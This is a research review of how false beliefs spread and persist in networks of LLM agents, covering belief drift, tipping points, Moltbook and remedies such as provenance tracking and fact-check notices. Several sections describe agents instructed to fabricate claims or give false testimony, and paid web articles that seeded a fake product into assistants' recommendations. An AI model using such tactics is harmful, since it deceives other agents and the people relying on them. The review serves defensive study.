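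In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) nevertheless found the bliss state in four of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic counted infinity symbols, celebratory emoji and affirmations in capitals as bliss, and put plain emoji exchanges in a separate category. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted a phase they call "symbolic compression", which could include such exchanges. They ran only five conversations per model and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify them, including its own conversations.

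Much of the late dialogue hardly makes a claim, so it is not clearly a false belief. But when Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed six models after these conversations, the models had become less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations and more likely to say that nature is conscious and truth is relative. This is *belief drift*, a steady change in what agents affirm that no new evidence explains. The opening prompt caused some of it, but the full conversation changed more answers than the prompt alone. The drift was not obviously harmful. The models also moved closer to the average person's view of how good and safe the world is, and most of them then responded safely to a greater number of dangerous requests.

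### When the two models differ

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its wording and content, then compared where each model ended up after debating a copy of itself and after debating a different model. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

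These distances reflect style as much as opinion, so Ko and Geiping also gave the models a questionnaire after each turn. When two copies of a model had no assigned side, they settled at a level of support typical of that model and did not become steadily more extreme. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their assigned positions, while Grok kept a strong one. So two models in conversation often influence each other without either becoming more certain.

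### Averaging, with and without drift

In the usual mathematical model of larger groups, which comes from Morris DeGroot's 1974 work, each agent repeatedly replaces its credence with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. An average lies between the highest and lowest values that go into it, so the credences in a connected group move closer together until everyone agrees. If every agent has equal influence overall, the group's average never changes, so the agents end up agreeing on the average of their starting credences. The network of who hears whom then affects only how quickly they agree.

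Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that language models don't follow this rule because each exchange also moves the group's average. A small example shows why this matters. Two agents start with credences of 0.20 and 0.60 in a false claim, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other in every round. With a drift of *b* per round, the rule is

new credence = own + ¼ × (other's − own) + *b*.

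The table compares no drift with a drift of 0.05.

| Round | No drift: agent 1 | No drift: agent 2 | Drift: agent 1 | Drift: agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without drift, the agents settle at their starting average of 0.40, but with it they become certain of the false claim in 12 rounds. If they had started with an average of 0.10, they would still have become certain, but in 18 rounds.

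This process differs from the loop between Ann and Ben, in which each treated the other's confidence as new evidence. Here the agents only average, and the rest of the change comes from drift. A single agent might drift just as far if someone kept asking it to reconsider.

### What eight small models did

Dhayalkar measured this drift in eight downloadable models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test used 15 true claims, 15 popular myths and 15 open questions. Each chat showed a credence that the model had apparently already stated, followed by another participant's credence. The model then gave a new credence, which Dhayalkar calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible two-digit answer. This avoids the randomness of a single reply.

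Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of the new credences fell outside the range between the model's old credence and its peer's, which averaging can't produce. The peer didn't cause all of this, because models also changed their answers when simply asked to think again. But when the two credences were at least 0.30 apart, 5 to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer's view.

Dhayalkar then fitted a rule to each model's answers and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. The table gives the average drift per exchange and shows how the simulations on false claims usually ended.

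| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on myths | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Accept the false claims |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Accept them |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Reject them |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Accept them in 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Accept them in 88% of runs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Reject them |
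| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Reject them |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Reject them |

The two smallest models drifted upward about equally on true claims and myths, so they were agreeing whether or not a claim was true. Llama-3.1-8B drifted toward the truth on both, which shows that drift can also correct a group. It may have been returning to what it learned in training after Dhayalkar gave it a different starting answer.

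The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B are harder to explain, since both models drifted slightly downward on myths but their simulated groups usually accepted the myths. The drift figures average over all 15 myths and every combination of starting credences, while the simulations used only two myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10 per cent of their brains. These two may have been unusually persuasive, or the models may have drifted upward from the particular credences the groups reached.

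Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 actual agents for eight rounds on the same claims. On the two myths, Llama-3.1-8B finished at an average credence of 0.14, Gemma-2-9B at 0.35, Mistral-7B at 0.47, Qwen2.5-7B at 0.73 and Gemma-3-4B at 0.79. These results support the general pattern of the simulations, but few of the groups came close to certainty. There were only two myths, so the exact ranking of the models could easily change.

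In seven of the eight models, simulated groups finished with lower average credence when agents stated their views with great confidence than when they stated the same numbers neutrally. These averages include true and uncertain claims as well as false ones, so they don't show that confident wording protects a group from false beliefs.

### Adoption curves and tipping points

In DeGroot's model, a neighbour's view always has the same weight. Banerjee and Moghaddas instead measured how the weight of one more endorsement depends on how many an agent has already seen. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast, such as the next day's temperature in Boston, and compared its probabilities of answering "adopt" and "decline". The results formed an S-shaped curve, in which the first few endorsements made little difference, the next few made a large one, and further ones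 added little.

The threshold is the number of endorsements at which the agent is equally likely to adopt or decline a claim. Mistral-7B's threshold was 2.1 for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. The threshold also depended on the source: for a plausible forecast, Qwen2.5-3B's was 3 when the endorsements came from experts and 9.4 when they came from unreliable peers.

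The instructions probably produced part of this pattern, because they told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. When Banerjee and Moghaddas described the agent as credulous, one peer was enough to persuade it, but no number of peers persuaded it when they described it as hardened. The standard curve therefore shows how these models behave when told to weigh their peers' opinions, and they may behave differently without that instruction.

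An S-shaped curve can create a *tipping point* in a group. Suppose agents rarely adopt a claim when 30 per cent of their peers accept it but usually do when 50 per cent accept it. A claim that starts with 30 per cent support will stall, but nearly all the agents will soon accept one that starts with 50 per cent. In groups of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that plausible forecasts usually took over and implausible ones usually did not. In a narrow range of plausibility between these, the same forecast took over in some runs and stalled in others under identical conditions.

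They also tested for *hysteresis*, in which a state takes more effort to undo than it would have taken to prevent. They made a growing share of the agents permanent believers until the whole group accepted the forecast, then reduced that share to zero. The group kept the belief. Hysteresis was largest for implausible forecasts, because these needed the largest share of permanent believers to become established. The models had no means of checking the forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show that groups hold on to known falsehoods in the same way.

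### Do the two papers disagree about networks?

Dhayalkar concludes that the shape of the network hardly matters, but Banerjee and Moghaddas found a considerable effect. They compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, with random networks that had the same average number of links. With Qwen2.5-3B, the forecast reached 67 per cent of agents in clustered networks and 43 per cent in random ones. The gap was smaller but still clear with Mistral-7B (83 against 65 per cent) and for forecasts of commuting times (62 against 48 per cent).

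Clustering helps false beliefs spread because agents need several endorsements before they accept a claim. In a ring where each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and accepts a claim once two neighbours do, two adjacent believers can convince everyone. The next agent along hears the claim from both and accepts it, then the next, until it has spread round the ring. In a random network, the two believers probably have few neighbours in common, so most of their neighbours hear the claim only once. Granovetter's argument that acquaintances spread new things better than close friends applies best when a single contact is enough.

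Dhayalkar's tests could not properly detect this effect because each agent heard from only one neighbour per round. The analysis also did not measure how clustered each simulated network was. It measured how well connected the network was and how many links its agents had on average, and these two measures explained none of the differences in the final average. In the groups of 12 actual agents, changing the network moved the final credence on myths by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

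Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks only near the tipping point, where small advantages matter most. Well above or below it, a claim would probably take over or stall in either kind of network, so the papers are compatible. The choice of model seems to matter more in general, but the network can determine the outcome when agents hear several peers at once and the claim is close to the tipping point. Dhayalkar's advice that designers can largely ignore the network is therefore too broad.

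### Would frontier models do the same?

Neither paper tested a frontier model. Banerjee and Moghaddas used only Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, and the largest model in Dhayalkar's study has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Even within this range, size alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will accept a myth, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted myths that the 3-billion-parameter one rejected.

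Frontier models would probably do better on familiar myths, which they often have the chance to learn about in training. But knowing that goldfish remember things for longer than three seconds doesn't help a model judge whether a colleague's contact list exists. The AI Village agents were among the leading models of their time and accepted a claim of this kind, though one incident can't show how common the problem is. Companies often don't release the token probabilities that Dhayalkar used, but researchers could measure drift in frontier models by asking them for a percentage many times and averaging the answers.

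### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

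Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used posting times to try to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting. Most agents used software that wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

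The estimated autonomous share is probably too low. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random one time in five would score 0.89, too irregular to count as autonomous, even though nobody prompted it. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If that gap counts, an agent with 20 other gaps of exactly four hours would score about 1.4 and appear human-influenced.

Li cites the shutdown as evidence for the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular schedules, which Li takes to mean that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular posters after the restart to automatic agents resuming before human operators did. These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the method.

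Li also traced six widely reported themes to the first agents that posted about them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular posters. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents. The manifestos began with an agent that scored 0.88, so it could have been autonomous or prompted. But they became seven times rarer after the restart, which Li considers a sign that they depended on people. Even when someone prompts an agent to post, they may leave the content to the model.

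The agents had little opportunity to reinforce these themes in conversation, whoever started them. Almost 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises other research that also found that agents mainly broadcast, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be only a thin imitation of human exchange. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) avoids claims about what the agents believe, because the site could not reliably verify who controlled an account.

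There is better evidence that tone spreads. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that hostile early posts in a thread were followed by more conflict in the replies, although agents usually withdrew before a quarrel escalated. Agents also posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personality their owners had given them. Some of the hostility may come from the thread's subject, which could make the replies hostile even if the agents didn't influence one another.

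## Why do false beliefs persist among AI agents, and what removes them?

On Moltbook, nobody could be sure where a theme had started. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a false claim in a closed network, where they know its origin and can later remove the agent that spread it.

### A planted claim

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, did this with 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented Xiaomi wristband. They compare the result to the *Mandela effect*, in which many people share the same false memory. It is named after the false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

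Each network had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim. The other five were "honest", meaning only that they had no such instructions. All six could search a small simulated web, which at first held only background pages that didn't mention the invented thing.

The fabricator began by sending messages and publishing an article. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched the web, read its neighbours' latest messages, gave a verdict on the claim and rewrote a private memory of up to 300 words. The fabricator published another article every round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim. The table shows how often honest agents accepted the claims, averaged over three network layouts.

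| Model | Asked directly, with no other information | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Some of this acceptance is reasonable. A person who found several articles about a new wristband, and nothing contradicting them, would probably believe them too. But the Qwen models also accepted 82.4 per cent of claims that contradicted a mathematical definition, a physical law or an institution's explicit rules, even though they could have rejected these claims without searching.

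Each agent that accepts the claim publishes an article that may persuade others, which creates a feedback loop. In further tests with Qwen3-8B, however, this loop made little difference. Honest agents accepted 84.4 per cent of claims when they published these articles and 83.1 per cent when they never published. They accepted 85.0 per cent with web search alone, but only 27.5 per cent with messages alone. Without any discussion, the model accepted 88.1 per cent of claims when one of ten search results was fabricated. For this model, the fabricator's articles acted mainly as a common source, like Ann and Ben's newspaper.

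### One claim, four agents

Repetition may matter more for a model that doubts a single article. In one run with GPT-5.5, the claim was that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in China in 2022. Four of the six agents, here called A to D, show how the claim spread.

1. A, the fabricator, published an article describing the band.
2. B and C accepted the claim, and each published an article of its own. Everything they had read about the band came from A.
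3. D found A's article as well, along with two pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered that it was uncertain because it lacked independent evidence.
4. In the next round, D received a message from B accepting the claim, and its search returned three articles, by A, B and C. D accepted the claim and published a fourth article.

D had asked for independent evidence and then accepted two retellings of A's article as that evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calculates the effect of this mistake for a claim that starts at even odds and reports that are each right 70 per cent of the time. Two agreeing reports justify 84.5 per cent confidence if they are independent, but only 70 per cent if one copies the other. By the same calculation, three agreeing reports, which is what D had, justify 92.7 per cent if they are independent and 70 per cent if two are copies of the first.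 The reports can look identical in both cases, so no rule based only on their content can always give the right answer.

Bara also measured the resulting overconfidence. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A program combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. The range contained it 94.0 per cent of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3 per cent of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent. Treating 16 estimates as independent caused no such drop when each came from a different memo.

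### After the fabricator leaves

Using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator at round 5 and let the honest agents continue to round 10. At every level of plausibility, acceptance stayed within 0.8 percentage points of where it had been. In parallel runs where the fabricator remained, acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher.

This resembles the hysteresis that Banerjee and Moghaddas found, but a simple explanation is that the fabricator's articles were still on the web and the honest agents had added more. Agents that searched in round 9 therefore found much the same evidence as in round 4. The experiment shows that silencing a source achieves little while its articles remain, but not that agents would keep the belief if the articles were removed too.

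The belief also affected later answers. When Yu and colleagues asked the agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, 13.1 to 75.8 per cent of answers included the invented one, depending on the model and whether it searched again. They also describe a real case from 2026 in which paid services published many web articles about a nonexistent fitness band, and several AI assistants recommended it.

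### A false witness

A false claim can outlast its source even when there is no web to store it. In Yan, Yue and colleagues' *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), five agents had to work out where an object was after several moves. Each had seen only some of the moves, but together they knew enough to find the answer. In one story, Hannah moved a turnip to a green bottle, and Lucas then moved it to a green pantry. Both of them saw this last move.

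The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When all five agents were honest, a majority reached the right answer in 72.50 per cent of runs. When one key witness lied, this fell to 14.17 per cent. Both figures exclude the key witness's vote. In about half of the failures with a lying witness, the agents agreed on the false answer, and in the rest they reached no agreement.

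The other witness to the last move told the truth, and the remaining agents cited both witnesses about equally often. But by the end, they endorsed the liar's answer in 70.7 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's in 25.4 per cent. Yan and colleagues conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. The way the researchers constructed the lies may partly explain this. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move, such as someone putting the turnip back in the bottle, and this kind of lie did the most damage. An agent that believes both witnesses will then give the wrong answer, because the invented move comes after the one the honest witness described.

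In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave its testimony and left before the discussion. When it said nothing useful, the other four agents found the right answer in 93 of 120 runs, so they usually didn't need its evidence. When it lied, they found the right answer in only 37. In the last round of discussion, 273 honest agents across these runs still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them adopted its answer. When the liar stayed, more agents cited the false testimony, but the final result was similar.

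Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority about as often as the participants (32 runs against 31) but a wrong one much less often (18 against 51). When they joined the discussion, wrong majorities across the whole group fell by 90 per cent, but correct ones fell too. The observers mostly made the group uncertain instead of wrong. This is useful when a wrong decision would be harmful, such as deleting the wrong files, but it doesn't help the group find the correct answer.

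### Warnings and corrections

Yu and colleagues tested four remedies on Qwen3-8B, all in networks where the fabricator left at round 5.

| Measure | When it applied | Claims accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% |
| "Official source" label on the original background pages | Throughout | 83.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess the evidence | Throughout | 79.7% |
| An article refuting the claim, added to the web | From round 6 | 57.1% |
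| A fact-check notice sent to every honest agent | From round 6 | 27.8% |

These results don't show that correction works better than prevention, because the two later measures named the false claim and the two earlier ones were general. The official pages didn't mention the invented thing, so labelling them gave agents no reason to reject it. A specific warning sent before the claim spread might have worked better than all four measures, but the study did not include one.

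The notice told agents that the claim was false and that they should not treat it as fact. The study tested only false claims, 540 in all, so it can't show whether agents would abandon a true claim just as readily after a mistaken notice. If they would, whoever controls the notices could also remove true beliefs.

### Recording where a claim came from

With a record of sources, or *provenance*, D would have known that all three articles about the wristband went back to A. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested such a record on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. Five agents in a row each wrote a "verified" summary for the next, although none could verify anything. When they passed on only text, 62.67 per cent of the claims kept their meaning to the end, compared with 96.95 per cent when they passed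 on each claim with its source, evidence, history and status as unsupported.

Besides the source, the record kept the claim in a separate field that agents could copy. No version of the test used such a field without the provenance, so the improvement may have little to do with knowing the source. Copying a false claim accurately also does not make it true, but the record lets a later agent see that nobody has confirmed it.

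Provenance has other limits. Bara points out that agents may lie about their sources, and that two sources with separate histories can still share an error that no record shows. In the turnip story, a perfect record would lead back to Hannah, who was present but lied. Separating first-hand evidence from relayed claims can therefore stop a group from counting Hannah's account five times, but it can't show whether her account is true. The observers who joined the discussion at one point returned to the original testimonies and still couldn't reliably tell which was true.

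The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that many current systems record sources or tool calls, but few connect these records to an agent's memory or to the claims it receives from other agents.

### Counting sources instead of reports

Agents also have to use the information about sources correctly. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed language models 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one or more news reports. Some versions included a note that all the reports came from a single story. The table shows how many claims were accepted by each of three models.

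| Evidence | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, with the note | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with the note | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and effectively ignored the note, while Gemini overcorrected. Three reports known to share a source should count as much as one report. Gemini accepted a single report 64 per cent of the time, but it accepted none of the claims when the note was present. Metales and colleagues found that models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note must have made Gemini reject true claims as well. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related failure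 in medicine, where models give too much weight to several papers from one clinical trial even though they can recognise that the papers are connected.

Developers can instead remove the copies before they reach a model. When Metales and colleagues kept one report from each group of detected copies, phi4 accepted 9 per cent of copied lies, down from between 57 and 67 per cent. Rewritten lies are harder to detect. A standard program for finding similar text linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles rewritten by a language model. The articles by B and C were probably rewrites of this kind. A second program, which checked whether a later report named any new people or places, caught most of the language model's rewrites but only 17 per cent of the reports that human journalists had based on a shared source.

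Counting each source only once can also discard real information. Suppose three people read the same accurate thermometer through fog, and each is right 65 per cent of the time about whether it shows frost. If they misread it independently and all report frost, the chance of frost is 86.5 per cent, starting from even odds. Counting them as one source gives only 65 per cent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this counting rule in similar cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. The rule gives the right answer only if the later reports are pure copies.

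Adding a judge doesn't necessarily help a group that shares its evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge who could see the original material made the decision. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) instead describes a way to train a model to change its answer in response to new evidence, but not when earlier evidence is relayed again. This reduced amplification in a simulation.

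### Memory, prior knowledge and other remedies

There is little direct evidence on whether deleting a false claim from agents' memories works. Deletion would probably not have been enough in Yu and colleagues' network, because an agent with an empty memory would have found the same articles at its next search. A cleanup would also have to cover the shared web, including articles by honest agents. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) adds that if a system treats its stored memories as independent, several entries from one source can outweigh a correct one, so deleting a single entry may not change the answer.

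Agents can also resist a false claim by comparing it with what they already know. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly alone and asked them again after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer 46.0 per cent of the time, but only 17.8 per cent when instructed to settle on its own answer first and justify any change. Comparing a claim with prior knowledge can't help much when the claim is about a wristband the model has never heard of, which may be why the reminder to think independently helped so little in Yu and colleagues' study.

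Training an agent to resist false claims can also make it reject correct information. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only to resist other agents, and it then abandoned 38.5 per cent of its correct answers even when every other agent supported them. Training it both to resist false claims and to accept correct guidance reduced this to 1.1 per cent, and the model gave in to false claims 21.5 per cent of the time, down from 99.5 per cent. Giving agents fixed beliefs in advance causes a similar problem when the facts change. In Metales and colleagues' tests, when three identical false reports contradicted a known fact, phi4 accepted the lie in 24 per cent of cases, but it also accepted only 20 per cent of genuine updates.

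*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents log every change of belief. Each entry would record the belief's strength and uncertainty, the evidence, the reliability of the source and the belief's vulnerability to manipulation. The system would block large changes backed by little evidence, and give less weight to agreement among sources that are not independent. A prototype reduced unsafe responses to deceptive material from 67.92 to 8.19 per cent. Neither this test nor a second one, on attacks through tools and memory, involved a false claim spreading through a group.

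Mixing models is a limited safeguard because they share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten different models acting as judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. In Cao and Dou's study, a chain of five different models passing on plain text preserved the meaning of only 31.33 per cent of claims, half as many as chains of a single model. But they tested only one order, and more than half of the loss occurred at the fourth model, Mistral, so the loss may have been due to Mistral rather than the mixture.

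Yu and colleagues also paired a Qwen3-8B fabricator with honest agents running other models. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10.0 per cent of a sample of 100 claims, compared with 47.2 per cent of the full set when the fabricator was also Opus 5. Acceptance among Llama-3.1-8B agents rose from 64.7 to 81.2 per cent. The quality of the fabricator's writing may matter more than whether the models differ.

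### Compared with a human outbreak

A false claim spreading among agents resembles mass psychogenic illness in some ways. The table compares the two.

| | Human outbreak | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Index case | Someone who is really ill, perhaps from an unrelated cause | An agent that makes a mistake or has instructions to deceive |
| Visible signs | Other people's symptoms, ambulances | Other agents' messages and articles |
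| Trusted source | Can start or spread the belief, as the Nepali guru did | Mixed evidence |
| Return to the group | Symptoms may come back | Not tested, but the same articles would still be there |
| Removing the source | Leaving the group and the building often brings quick recovery | Withdrawing the fabricator changes almost nothing |

The index cases are less alike than they appear in the table. The teacher in McMinnville felt ill and wasn't trying to persuade anyone, whereas the fabricators and false witnesses in these experiments had been told to lie. The agent in the AI Village that invented a contact list is closer to the teacher, because it started a false belief by mistake.

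Visible signs work similarly. D took the other agents' articles as evidence that the wristband was real, much as onlookers at a school take ambulances as evidence of danger. The role of trust is less clear. One of Banerjee and Moghaddas's small models gave experts more weight than unreliable peers. But when Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, none of their four models accepted more false claims, and two accepted considerably fewer.

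The difference in recovery comes partly from what investigators removed. Students who went home from McMinnville left behind the building, the crowd and the sight of other people falling ill. When Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator, the honest agents stayed together and kept their access to its articles. A fairer comparison would disconnect the agents from each other and from the web, then reconnect them to see whether the belief returned. The human counterpart of the fact-check notice is the calm announcement that doctors recommend during an outbreak. The notice's effect is easier to measure because researchers can rerun the same network without it.

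The comparison fails most clearly on anxiety and bodily symptoms. Agents have neither, so a false claim can't give them a headache that then seems to confirm it. The articles that agents write after accepting a claim have a similar role, but they added almost nothing to the spread in the tests with Qwen3-8B. Advice about reassurance, rest or the embarrassment of a psychogenic diagnosis therefore has no obvious use for agents.

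Symptoms usually fade, while an article on a server stays unchanged until someone deletes it. An agent's memory is less stable than an article because the agent keeps rewriting it. Xu and colleagues had models summarise a misleading discussion and answer again later from the summary alone. GPT-5's rate of switching to a wrong answer fell from 27.4 per cent during the discussion to 3.0 per cent afterwards, and most other models also improved. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell only from 53.3 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.7 to 85.1 per cent.
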